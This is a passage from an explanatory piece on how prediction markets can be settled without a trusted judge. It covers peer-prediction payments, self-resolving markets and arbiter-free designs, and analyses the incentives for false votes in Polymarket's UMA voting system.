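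This kind of payment is called peer prediction. It works because a voter can infer something from her own evidence about what other voters have seen. Someone who reads that the Cleveland Cavaliers won the 2016 NBA finals can be fairly sure that the other voters have read the same.

A fixed reward for agreement, like SchellingCoin's, encourages a voter to give whichever answer she expects from most of the others, even if her own evidence points the other way. The "1/prior" payment corrects for this by paying more for agreement on the answer that seemed less likely beforehand. Let *μ* be the probability, before a voter looks at any evidence, that another voter's evidence will point to yes. Freeman and colleagues take it from the market's closing price. Each voter receives

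- *k*(1 − *μ*) if she and her peer both report yes,
- *kμ* if they both report no,
- nothing if they disagree,

where *k* is a sum of money that sets the scale. The two rewards are in the ratio 1/*μ* to 1/(1 − *μ*), which gives the method its name.

A voter with evidence for yes believes her peer will report yes with probability *μ*₁, and a voter with evidence for no puts that probability at *μ*₀. With evidence for yes, she expects to be paid *μ*₁*k*(1 − *μ*) for reporting yes and (1 − *μ*₁)*kμ* for reporting no, so she expects lying to cost her *k*(*μ*₁ − *μ*). With evidence for no, she expects lying to cost her *k*(*μ* − *μ*₀). Both costs are positive if her evidence makes her think others are more likely to have seen the same thing, even if she still expects to be in the minority.

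### Why the midpoint replaces the prior

One of those costs can be very small. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a market on whether the Democratic presidential candidate will lead the polls at the end of the month. One in ten voters reads only conservative sources, which always put the Republican ahead, and another tenth read only liberal sources, which always put the Democrat ahead. The market closes at 89 cents.

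A voter who checks a moderate source and finds the Democrat ahead cannot think that more than 90% of the others will say so, which is hardly more than the 89% she started with. If she finds the Republican ahead, her estimate drops to about 10%. With *k* at $100, the cost of lying is very uneven:

| What her source says | Cost of lying, using the prior | Cost of lying, using the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
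| Democrat ahead | $1 | $40 |
| Republican ahead | $79 | $40 |

In the first case, even a small bet against the Democrat would make lying worthwhile. Freeman and colleagues therefore replace *μ* in the payments with the midpoint of the two updated beliefs, (*μ*₀ + *μ*₁)/2. Lying then costs *kδ*/2 whatever the evidence, where *δ* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ is what they call the update strength. It is close to 1 for a question like who won the NBA finals and lower for one like whether a candidate lied in a debate.

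### A share that pays the fraction of yes votes

The mechanism also makes a Yes share pay, in dollars, the fraction of voters who report yes, so it pays 70 cents if seven out of ten do. With *m* voters, each can change the payout by only 1/*m* of a dollar.

Fractional payouts cap what a voter can gain by lying, but do not always reduce it. Under majority rule, a false vote was worth a little under $500 to the voter with 10,000 shares on a panel of nine, or about $2,700 if the question was unclear. With fractional payouts, a false vote always changes the value of her shares, by $1,111 in both cases. The organizer can therefore calculate in advance how much gain its payments to voters must exceed.

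Fractional payouts also give a badly worded question an outcome. If voters disagree about what it meant and 60% report Yes, Yes pays 60 cents, so traders are explicitly betting on what the voters will report.

### What honesty costs

A voter who holds *n* shares, or has sold that many short, can gain |*n*|/*m* dollars from a false vote. If the other voters are honest, the vote costs her *kδ*/2 in expected pay. Honesty is her best choice when the cost is at least as large as the gain, which means

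*k* ≥ 2|*n*|/(*mδ*).

In the inequality *pn* > *L*, the fractional payout replaces *p* with 1/*m*, and the payment scheme makes *L* equal to *kδ*/2.

Suppose the largest position any voter holds is 500 shares, there are ten voters, and *δ* is 0.8. Then *k* must be at least 1,000/8, or $125. At that minimum, a false vote adds $50 to the value of the 500 shares and lowers the voter's expected pay by $50. Nobody can receive more than *k*, so the organizer pays at most $1,250, and probably much less. If *μ*₁ is 0.9 and *μ*₀ is 0.1, each voter gets $62.50 for a match. Honest voters match 90% of the time, so the expected total is about $563.

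The number of voters does not affect the $1,250 total. With 100 voters, each can move the payout by only one cent, so *k* falls to $12.50, but there are ten times as many voters to pay.

Panel size does affect whether voters do any work. If the market closed at 50 cents, a voter with no shares on the ten-voter panel expects $31.25 from guessing and $56.25 from checking the evidence, a gain of $25. On the 100-voter panel the gain is $2.50, and many people would not read a long set of rules for that.

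### How the fee limits a voter's position

The organizer cannot see which trades belong to voters, so it uses the trading fee to limit *n*. A trader who buys a share pays a fee equal to a fraction *f* of the price, and one who sells short pays the same fraction of $1 minus the price. In both cases the fee is a fixed percentage of the most she could lose.

With a 5% fee, someone who sells a share short at 4.76 cents could lose 95.24 cents, and the fee on that amount is 4.76 cents, the same as the sale price. She would gain nothing for taking the risk, so nobody sells short below that price. In general, the price should not fall below *f*/(1 + *f*), and a voter who spends at most *B* dollars can buy at most *B*(1 + *f*)/*f* shares. The attacker who spent $200 on 10,000 shares at 2 cents each would get at most 4,200 shares for the same money. A fee on winnings alone would not have this effect.

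The argument seems to have a gap, though. Traders pay no fee when they sell back shares they already own, so people who give up on Yes late in the market could push its price below the floor. Also charging the fee on those sales would close the gap.

Let *M* be the total that all traders could lose in the worst case. The fee raises *fM*. The most that voters can cost is *mk*, which is 2|*n*|/*δ*. Putting in the largest possible position gives

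*fM* ≥ 2*B*(1 + *f*)/(*fδ*).

If no voter spends more than a thousandth of *M* and the question is perfectly clear (*δ* = 1), this becomes *f*² ≥ 0.002(1 + *f*), and the lowest fee that works is about 4.6%. Freeman and colleagues read it from their graph as roughly 4%. In a market with $1 million at risk, a voter with $1,000 could hold up to about 22,900 shares, and the fee would raise about $45,700 to give her and the other voters an incentive to vote honestly.

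The same formula gives these minimum fees:

| Most that one voter spends, as a share of *M* | *δ* = 1 | *δ* = 0.8 | *δ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 17% | 29% |

The fee rises roughly with the square root of the voter's spending because a higher fee both raises more money and reduces the number of shares she can buy. Small markets are harder because a single enthusiast may supply 1% of the money.

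These figures assume a voter buys every share at the lowest possible price, perhaps by returning each time the price drops. Freeman and colleagues also consider traders who enter the market only once and push the price up as they buy. The higher a setting called *b*, the less a given purchase moves the price. With *b* at 1,000 and a 5% fee, $1,000 buys at most about 3,600 shares, compared with 21,000 if the price stayed at its floor. A fee below 5% is then enough for a clear question even if one voter supplies 2% of the money, and about 5% is enough when *δ* is 0.3 and she supplies 0.5%.

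The lower fees are less convincing. Traders in the model are anonymous, so a voter can come back under another name. The market is also very thin for its size. At that setting, about $620 moves the price from 50 to 73 cents, even though the calculation assumes traders have $1 million at risk.

### When the assumptions fail

The organizer has to guess *B*. If the organizer sets the fee for voters who spend $1,000 and one of them spends $10,000 at the same prices, she gains ten times as much from a false vote as it costs her. Freeman and colleagues reply that the organizer can assign voters after trading closes, so most conflicts would involve people who happened to have bet on a market they were later asked to judge. A trader with a large position could still bribe the voters once the organizer has chosen them, and *B* does not cover bets on the same question at another site.

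The condition also protects against only one liar at a time. Suppose each of the ten voters, with *k* at $125, holds 500 Yes shares and has evidence for No. If two of them agree to lie, they move the payout by 20 cents a share, so each gains $100 on her shares. Each loses only about $44 in expected pay, because the organizer might compare her answer with her partner's.

If all ten lie, each receives $500 for her shares and $62.50 for agreeing with her peer, whereas each expects about $101 if all ten are honest. Nobody wants to switch to the truth alone, because she would lose $50 on her shares and all of her pay. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that voters may do better by giving answers unrelated to their evidence, and they suggest that methods using several questions might help.

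The organizer also needs to know *δ*. If it assumes 0.8 and the true figure is 0.4, lying costs $25 instead of $50, even if the organizer has the midpoint right. A single *δ* may not fit everyone, either. In the polling example, someone who knows that her conservative source always puts the Republican ahead learns nothing from reading it. She still expects 89% of the others to report the Democrat, and with *k* at $100 the midpoint payment gives her $39 more for reporting the Democrat than for truthfully reporting that her source put the Republican ahead. Under the original 1/prior payment, she would have been indifferent between the two reports.

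### Infochain and customers who want refunds

*Infochain* (Goel, van Schreven and colleagues, 2019) applied peer prediction to voters whose outside stake is in something other than a prediction market. Its example is a web service that promises to respond within a second and refunds customers if it is slower. The customers themselves report whether the service kept its promise. Those who report bad service receive the full refund multiplied by the fraction of customers who reported it, which gives every customer a reason to complain.

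Infochain has no market price to use as a prior, so it uses *R*, the frequency of each answer across all the questions on the system. A customer whose answer matches her peer's gets *α*(1/*R* − 1), and otherwise she loses *α*, which sets the scale as *k* did above. Goel and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if *α* is large enough. For a service that is good 95% of the time and customers whose experiences are only slightly correlated, they calculate that the average payment per customer is 1.2% of the refund with ten customers and 0.7% with 25.

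Individual gains and losses can be much larger than those averages. With a $100 refund and ten customers, their formula requires an *α* of about $65. Two customers who both report good service then get about $3 each, while a customer who disagrees with her peer loses $65 from her deposit, even if both were honest. Two who both report bad service get more than $1,200 each. Few people would accept these terms to report on a slow website, but anyone who could arrange to be matched with a friend would find them very attractive.

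The system runs on Ethereum. Customers submit scrambled answers and reveal them later, as in SchellingCoin, and up to 42 answers fit into one submission to save on fees. Goel and colleagues tested it with response times that 339 users had recorded for 5,825 web services. They simulated the customers' behaviour, however, making half honest, a quarter random and a quarter dishonest. The test therefore measures what the system costs to run and provides no evidence that the payments make people honest.

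Freeman and colleagues use the closing price as the prior, which assumes that traders were honest. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020), a follow-up paper, describes a mechanism that needs no price, only an estimate of how strongly voters' evidence is correlated. If the estimate is too low, the organizer pays more than necessary, but honesty remains an equilibrium.

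It also covers the case where everyone lies. No payment scheme can make honesty more profitable than universal lying without paying out more than the liars would have received in refunds. But if customers believe that even a small group of the others will tell the truth regardless of money, and the payments are large enough, universal lying is no longer stable. Nobody has to know who belongs to the honest group.

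Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings assume that everyone wants the same false answer and that the payout rises smoothly with the number of people who give it. They leave opposing interests to future work and report that threshold payouts lead to different results. An ordinary prediction market has both opposing interests and a threshold payout.

### Scoring voters across several questions

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a method that gives voters no reward for blind agreement. A voter earns a point if she matches her peer on a shared question, and loses a point if her answer to a second question matches her peer's answer to a third. If everyone always says yes, each voter gains one point and loses one. If yes and no are equally common and honest voters agree 90% of the time, an honest voter averages 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4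 points.

This works less well for people who have bet, because they want to lie about only one question. Suppose the voters all say yes on the market where they hold Yes shares and answer honestly on the others. They always match on that question and still lose a point only half the time, so they average 0.5 points, more than they would earn by being honest. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly rule out voters who care about the result for other reasons.

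A later method, DMI, can score voters on as few as four yes/no questions, and it has a similar weakness. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proves that honesty remains an equilibrium when voters see all the questions before answering any. But in his example, two voters who always see the same evidence average a quarter of a point when they answer honestly, and get a full point if both answer yes, no, yes, no without looking at the evidence.

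Evidence that varies in strength causes a different problem. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) considers voters who should say yes if their evidence is stronger than some cut-off. Under a simple reward for agreement, a voter whose evidence is just above a high cut-off expects most of the others to be below it, so she says no. This raises the effective cut-off, so voters just above the new one also say no, and eventually everyone does. Scoring across several questions can prevent this drift, but the organizer then has little control over where the cut-off settles. In a market on whether a candidate lied, the payment rule might therefore affect what voters count as a lie.

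Experiments give mixed support to the theory. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a repeated game in which online workers told the truth less often under peer prediction than when they had no financial reason to be honest. They had learned from the payments to coordinate on other answers. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which this did not seem to be a problem, although that study offered more possible answers, which makes coordination harder.

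Occasional checks by someone trustworthy may work better. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao et al. (2020) study a scheme that rewards people for matching the truth on a random sample of questions and pays them regardless of their answers on the rest. They show that it gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes and needs fewer checks. For the ten voters with 500 shares each, an organizer could check one market in 20 at random and take about $1,100 from anyone who had voted wrongly. A false vote would then carry an expected penalty of about $55, more than the $50 the voter gains from it, even if all the others lie. At $2,000 a hearing, the checks would cost an average of $100 per market, but each voter would have to deposit $1,100 in advance.

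### Why trading platforms have not adopted it

Rahman and colleagues find no use of these schemes in practice. The reasons they give include that the schemes are complicated to run and can fail when voters rely on a common source. If all ten voters read the same mistaken article, they agree with each other and collect their full pay. The schemes are also vulnerable to people who vote under several identities. Someone who controls three of the ten votes can move the payout by 30 cents, and the organizer may compare her answers with each other. Freeman and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the organizer can verify who the voters are, which is hard on a platform that anyone can join under any name.

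Fractional payouts are another obstacle. Liu and colleagues leave both Freeman's mechanism and Infochain out of their comparison of settlement designs because current markets pay all or nothing. Traders have good reason to prefer all-or-nothing payouts, because with fractional ones someone who correctly buys Yes at 95 cents loses 5 cents a share if one voter in ten gets the answer wrong.

A platform could keep all-or-nothing shares and adopt only the payments to voters, but guaranteeing honesty would cost much more. A single vote could change the value of 500 shares by the full $500. To keep a voter honest even when she is sure that hers is the deciding vote, *k* has to rise from $125 to $1,250, which raises the most the organizer might pay from $1,250 to $12,500. That maximum now depends on the number of voters, because adding voters does not reduce what the deciding one can gain. For the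 clear question with $1 million at risk, the minimum fee with a panel of ten would rise from 4.6% to about 15%.

*Upshot One*, a draft white paper by Emmons and Peluso (2020), describes an oracle that would use DMI to score random committees of three. Voters would deposit money to take part, and larger deposits would improve their chances of selection. Anyone who disagreed with an answer could fork the system. DMI works only on questions that look alike in advance, so voters would first have to sort the questions into groups, and the system would also use DMI to pay them for sorting.

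## Markets that settle on their own forecasts

Freeman's mechanism requires voters who can find out what happened, which is impossible for some questions. For example, no experiment will show who would have won the 2016 US presidential election if Russia had not interfered. Several researchers have therefore proposed markets that pay people according to the market's own forecasts, so everyone who bets also helps decide the answer.

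### Paying on the closing price

The simplest version pays on the price at which the market closes. Suppose the market maker uses the logarithmic rule from the Alice and Bob model, with the closing price *r* in place of the outcome. A trader who moves the price from *q*₁ to *q*₂ receives

*r* ln(*q*₂/*q*₁) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*₂)/(1 − *q*₁)),

which is multiplied by $100 in the examples below. For any *r*, this is largest when *q*₂ equals *r*, so each trader tries to predict the closing price.

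When a market settles on its own final price, whoever trades last chooses that price. A trader who knows the market is about to close can move it from 50% to 99% and collect $63.71, whatever the truth. Other traders then have to guess what the last trader will do. John Maynard Keynes had a similar worry about stock markets, which he compared to a beauty contest where people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

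*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) argues that traders may bet honestly even when a market settles on its own forecast. They need something to coordinate on, and the question itself may be the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed. This is Buterin's argument for SchellingCoin, applied to prices instead of votes.

To test this, researchers asked six people to estimate the proportion of black balls in an imaginary urn. In each of ten rounds, three people traded in a market that paid on the true proportion and three in one that paid on its own closing price. Both groups saw the same five random draws from the urn. They bet with points, worth £1 per hundred, and did not know when trading would stop.

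The markets that paid on their own price had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all the difference came from one round, in which the urn was 28% black and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the errors were about 0.013 and 0.014.

Two of the six participants could not clearly explain how the two kinds of market differed. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgment based on the draws, which may have encouraged people to bet on the urn. Ahlstrom-Vij's follow-up, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, again found the two kinds about equally accurate. But nobody in the urn experiment had reason to want a false answer, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the slightest sign of manipulation might destroy the convention of betting honestly.

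Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, have more experience with manipulation. Its guide to such markets, *Self-resolving*, says they are generally not a good idea, "as many experiments have demonstrated", but gives no figures. It reports that they have worked acceptably for many low-stakes questions when the market's author promised to overrule a price that looked manipulated, though this again relies on a judge. It suggests instead settling on a poll, or settling normally with some probability and otherwise canceling the bets.

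### Paying the last forecasters a flat fee

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, keep the formula but change who is paid by it. Their market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her own private evidence, and reports a probability. Nobody reports twice.
2. After each report, the market stops with a small probability *α*.
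3. The last forecast becomes *r*, and the organizer uses the formula to pay everyone except the last *k* forecasters. (Here *k* is a number of people.)
4. The last *k*, including the one who supplied *r*, each receive a flat fee.

To score an average of *T* people, an organizer sets *α* at 1/(*T* + *k*). If *T* is 20 and *k* is 13, the market attracts 33 forecasters on average. When a forecaster reports, she has a 67% chance of being scored and a 3% chance of being the last.

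In a small example market, *k* is two and only four people report before it stops. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each person's evidence is right two times in three, so evidence for yes doubles the odds of yes and evidence for no halves them.

| Forecaster | Evidence | Forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 66.7% | $14.91 |
| 2 | No | 50% | −$14.91 |
| 3 | Yes | 66.7% | Flat fee |
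| 4 | Yes | 80% | Flat fee |

Forecaster 2 was honest and lost money. If she had pretended to have evidence for yes, the others would have believed her, the final forecast would have been 94%, and she would have earned $14.15. But she could not know that the next two people would both see evidence for yes. When she reported, she could expect to earn $5.89 by being honest and $1.31 by pretending.

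As in the Alice and Bob model, the organizer's cost is limited, here to about $69 plus the flat fees.

### Why later evidence discourages lying

If a forecaster is honest and the people after her believe her, the final forecast will on average equal her own. But they will also believe her if she lies. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50% and the first forecaster's evidence usually moves her to 49%, but occasionally to 99%. Suppose she sees the usual evidence and the only person after her has very weak evidence. She then earns about 2 cents by reporting honestly and about $64 by claiming 99%.

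The lie becomes less profitable as more people with independent evidence forecast after her. If each person's evidence is right two times in three, the lie earns her an average of $51 with five later forecasters and $4.20 with 12. With 13, it loses her an average of $3.38.

The main theorem says that if *k* is large enough, honesty is an equilibrium: a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest does strictly worse by lying. The proof limits how far a lie can shift the final forecast. The gap between a forecaster's true belief and the final forecast she expects is at most

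¼ × ((1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*)) × *ρ*^*k*.

Here *η* is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence has under either answer. The overlap *ρ* is 1 if the evidence is useless and 0 if it settles the question. When evidence is right two times in three, *ρ* is about 0.94, and it takes 62 later forecasters to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. When it is right nine times in ten, 11 are enough.

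A lie can become unprofitable well before the gap is that small. For evidence that is right two times in three, the theorem's formula requires only six later forecasters. But this does not seem to hold when the market is nearly certain. If the forecast is 98.5% and a forecaster's evidence points to yes, she expects 23 cents for reporting honestly and 32 cents for pretending it points to no, because six more people with modest evidence are not enough to expose her. The amounts are tiny, but an organizer might want to stop such a market early.

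The theorem also assumes that forecasters are rational, indifferent to risk, and share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs given the same evidence. Each can work out what evidence earlier forecasters saw from how they moved the forecast. Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and given the true answer, one person's evidence doesn't help predict another's. This last assumption fails if 13 people have all read the same article, because the thirteenth then adds no evidence that would expose a lie.

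Srinivasan and colleagues note that evidence may not be independent in this way when people differ in effort or expertise. They leave risk aversion for later work and call testing the mechanism on real forecasters the most important next step. The urn experiment did not test the mechanism, because it paid the last trader based on the price she had set.

### Which conflicts remain

The flat fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the person who sets *r* makes no money in the market from the value she chooses. The trick that earned the last trader $63.71 now earns her only the fee. Earlier forecasters do have a stake in *r*, but later ones limit their influence over it.

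The fee does not remove the incentive created by positions held elsewhere. Suppose the honest forecast is 20%, and a forecaster holds 10,000 Yes shares on another site that pays $1 a share if the final forecast is above 50%. Suppose also that *k* is 13, *α* is 1/33, and she reports 60%. Her chance of being last is worth about $303. Even if later forecasters recognize that her report is false and return to 20%, she loses only about $22 on average inside the market. To deter her, the organizer would have to make all the scored payments about 14 times as large, and even that would not be enough if later forecasters believed her.

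People can also agree on a false report. If everyone announces the same number regardless of the evidence, the formula pays only the first forecaster. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this makes such an agreement unattractive, but it may still appeal to a group that shares its winnings. In the four-person market, honest reports earn the first two people an average of $10.71 between them. If all four agree to report 99%, the first earns $63.71 and can pay the others.

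One variant pays people before the market stops by scoring each forecaster against someone a fixed number of places later. It is easier to exploit because, if that number is even, forecasters who alternate between 0 and 100% can earn unlimited amounts. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer to score against a single final forecast.

A person who uses several names causes problems for both *k* and *α*. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, point out that a platform that does not know who its users are can exclude the last *k* trades from scoring, but not the last *k* traders. Someone who reports under a new name after every honest forecaster has about a 49% chance of making the final report. She also collects flat fees, although her extra reports contain no new evidence.

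Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* limits positions more directly. Each person buys or sells a single share at a fixed price, and the share pays the fraction of yes answers, as in Freeman's mechanism. Nobody can build up a large position inside that market, but this too requires ensuring that no one trades under several identities.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), Peter McCluskey estimates that if *M* of the *N* traders are pushing the forecast in one direction, the chance that one of them distorts the result is about *M*/*N*. He considers this an important improvement on paying at the closing price, which doesn't reliably reward traders for opposing a manipulator. But he finds it easier to believe that traders will be honest if there is at least a small chance that the truth will eventually settle the market.

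McCluskey expects the design to be most useful for questions on which later traders will know more than earlier ones but never be certain. His example is a market in spring 2020 on whether a social media site should suppress claims that COVID came from a laboratory. He thinks the design would probably improve prediction markets modestly, but is moderately concerned about manipulation.

### When forecasters start from different beliefs

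Brown and McCormick considered the mechanism for a system in which people bet on whether one claim is relevant to another, a question no outside source can settle. Their main objection is that the mechanism assumes a common prior. In their example, two groups of traders start from different beliefs. The groups cannot simply ignore each other's forecasts, because the last forecaster belongs to one group and her forecast determines what members of the other are paid.

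Suppose two thirds of the forecasters believe the answer is 90% likely to be yes, the rest believe it is 30% likely, and neither group learns anything from the other. If everyone else is honest, a member of the smaller group expects the final forecast to average 70%, so she earns most by reporting 70%, although she believes 30%.

Brown and McCormick conclude that the mechanism is not generally truthful when priors differ. They suggest that it might tolerate small differences, but that large ones may make the result resemble a token-weighted vote. One possible safeguard is to settle the market only if the last *k* prices are close together.

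This is a serious weakness in a system for settling disputes. People with a common prior who learn each other's evidence must end up agreeing. But bettors who knew every fact about the 2024 World Blitz title could still disagree about whether shares in Carlsen should pay out, and more evidence would not have helped.

### Letting the losing shares become worthless

*Decentralized Prediction Market without Arbiters* (Bentov, Mizrahi and Rosenfeld, 2017) proposes another way to avoid votes. The market would run on a modified version of Bitcoin and never declare a result. Anyone could turn one coin into a Yes share and a No share, or turn a pair back into a coin.

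Suppose a trader splits 5,000 coins into Yes and No shares on whether Barack Obama will win re-election in 2012, and sells the No shares for 1,500 coins. After he wins, No shares are nearly worthless. She buys back 5,000 of them for 5 coins and combines them with her Yes shares to recover her original 5,000 coins, making a profit of 1,495 coins.

Bentov and colleagues give winners another option if the holders of the losing shares refuse to sell cheaply. A trader can turn her Yes shares into coins permanently labelled "Obama won" and spend them wherever people accept that label. A shop might charge 803 labelled coins for something that costs 800 ordinary ones. The shopkeeper then judges the outcome and probably has no bet on the election, although some shopkeepers may.

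How much the winners receive depends on what labelled coins are worth. Bentov and colleagues calculate the likely result of bargaining between 30 people who each hold a winning share and 25 who each hold a losing one:

| Value of a labelled coin | Value of a winning share | Value of a losing share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of an ordinary coin | 0.33 coins | 0.67 coins |
| 75% of an ordinary coin | 0.81 coins | 0.19 coins |

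If few people accept the label, the losing shares are worth more than the winning ones, because they are scarcer and everyone holding a winning share needs a losing one to complete a pair.

A trader who owns many shares can profit by destroying some to make the rest scarcer. Suppose labelled coins are worthless and one person secretly owns all 100 winning shares, while 100 other people hold one losing share each. She can raise the value of her holding from 50 coins to about 70.6 by destroying 16 of her shares. Someone who owns all the losing shares can do the same, but gains less as labelled coins become more valuable.

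The design therefore works best when nearly everyone knows the answer and many people hold the losing shares. Bentov and colleagues expect it to suit presidential elections and recommend trusted arbiters for obscure events. Even a famous event can lead to a dispute if the question is unclear. The researchers suggest that a market on the 2000 US election should have asked whether Al Gore would be inaugurated as the 43rd president, since shopkeepers might never have agreed on who "won".

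## Polymarket and UMA: how the vote works and who casts it

Bentov and colleagues recommended trusted arbiters for obscure events. Polymarket lists many such events, and since 2022 it has left disputes about them to people who own UMA, a cryptocurrency that anyone can buy. Chepkova writes in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) that relying on outsiders also helped Polymarket argue that its offshore platform was beyond the CFTC's reach. Most voters are anonymous, and nothing stops them from ruling on markets they have bet on (Osipovich and Kessler, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

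UMA does not settle all of Polymarket's markets. Company staff settle markets on Polymarket's separate US exchange, according to PolymarketGuide's *Oracles*, and a price feed settles short-term markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

UMA is an optimistic oracle, which means that it accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it in time. Polymarket's documentation sets out the steps:

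1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market settles on that answer, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
2. Anyone who objects posts a bond of the same size, and the market then needs a new proposal.
3. If someone challenges the new proposal too, UMA holders debate the question for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service.
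4. UMA holders vote, which takes about 48 hours.

A market that goes through all four steps takes four to six days to settle, and people can trade its shares throughout.

Few markets get that far. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed the process from blockchain records and counted 1,604 challenges among 159,447 proposals, about one in 100. After a first challenge, the next proposal typically came within 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the market's contract version.

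The extra round lets people fix simple mistakes, such as answering too soon. UMA's *FAQs* gives the example of someone who names the Eagles as Super Bowl winners five minutes before the game ends. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited some of the code, UMA's voters eventually rule on the first challenge, but their ruling decides only who gets the bonds. The market follows the newer proposal. This may be one reason so many of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues examined ended in "too early". Voters answered yes in 25% of them, no in 19%, and "unknown", which pays each side 50 cents a share, in 2%.

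A successful challenger gets back her own bond and half of the proposer's, a profit of $375, while an unsuccessful one loses $750. Someone with no shares can therefore expect to profit from a challenge only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the answer is wrong. A bettor can be much less sure and still expect to profit. If she holds 10,000 shares in the answer that is about to lose, challenging both proposals costs her at most $1,500. If the voters side with her both times, she makes $10,750, so forcing a vote is worthwhile if she has more than about a 12% chance of winning it.

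### Counting the tokens

To vote, people must stake their tokens, which means depositing them with UMA. Each staked token counts as one vote. Voters submit scrambled answers during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24, much as in SchellingCoin.

UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the voting system introduced in 2023. A result requires votes representing at least 5 million tokens, and holders of 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. A vote that fails either requirement "rolls" into another round, and after four rolls UMA can delete the question. The system that OpenZeppelin (2022) audited required more than half of the votes cast to agree.

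The 65% threshold applies to all staked tokens, so agreement is harder to reach when some holders do not vote. If holders of 80% of the stake vote, about 81% of the votes cast must agree. Holders of slightly more than 35% of the stake can block any result, even if they cannot get the one they want.

UMA's *FAQs* also states that an attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens. That overstates the difficulty, because only staked tokens count. A mid-2026 snapshot of Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed 19.8 million tokens staked and 12.85 million needed for a result. The total supply was roughly 90 million, so existing voters with about 14% of it could settle any question. An outsider staking new tokens would need about 37 million, or 41% of the supply, because her stake would raise the total staked. She would need fewer if she bought tokens from existing voters.

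### What a false vote costs

Each time a voter chooses a losing answer or misses a vote, UMA takes 0.1% of her stake and divides it among those who voted for the winning answer. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor's (2026) investigation for Barron's, gives a token price of 51 cents, which makes a stake of 10,000 tokens worth $5,100. A voter with that stake loses $5.10 when she votes for a losing answer. She also misses a payment of about $1.28 if voters holding a fifth of all staked tokens choose a losing answer or don't vote.

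So *L* in the inequality *pn* > *L* is at most about $6.40. If she holds 10,000 shares in the false answer, she gains on average by lying when her vote has more than about a 1 in 1,600 chance of deciding the result.

A larger stake does not solve this. A voter with 10% of the staked tokens could lose about $1,260, or 200 times as much, but she is also very roughly 200 times as likely to decide the result. The fine works well when the answer is so obvious that no single voter could change the result, but it gives little protection in a close vote, because a voter is then about as likely to be fined for telling the truth as for lying.

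Polymarket told Barron's that slashing creates "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever else a voter may hold. A $5 fine is hardly a strong disincentive. UMA relies more on the price of its token. It argues that a corrupt ruling would make the token nearly worthless, and that voters could not sell in time because they have to wait seven days to withdraw their stake. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* concedes that this is "probably not entirely true", since attackers could likely still sell their tokens for something.

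The threat of a collapse in UMA's price deters large holders much more than small ones. The voter with 10% of the stake has about $1 million in tokens, so she would need a very large bet to make a collapse worthwhile. But the voter with $5,100 in tokens and $10,000 riding on the false answer would come out ahead even if UMA fell to zero. A fall in UMA's price also costs honest voters as much per token as liars, whereas in an Augur fork the loss is supposed to fall on tokens sent to the false side.

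The fines press voters to keep voting and to agree. Staking earned about 17% a year, and UMA had chosen the 0.1% rate so that someone who missed every vote would roughly break even. At that yield, about 160 missed votes would wipe out a year's rewards. Devor counted 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than 11 a day. Someone who missed them all would have lost about 30% of their stake that month. Few people without a strong interest in prediction markets would want to read that many disputes.

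### Who may propose an answer

Anyone could propose an answer until August 2025, when UMA holders approved a new version of the oracle that accepts proposals only from a list of approved accounts. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 accounts, belonging to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose, but PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist* says that most markets now accept proposals only from the list.

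The rules have since become looser. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires five proposals in the previous six months, again with accuracy above 95%, so anyone with 20 proposals or fewer needs a perfect record. The criteria do not mention bets, so an approved proposer can still hold shares in the market.

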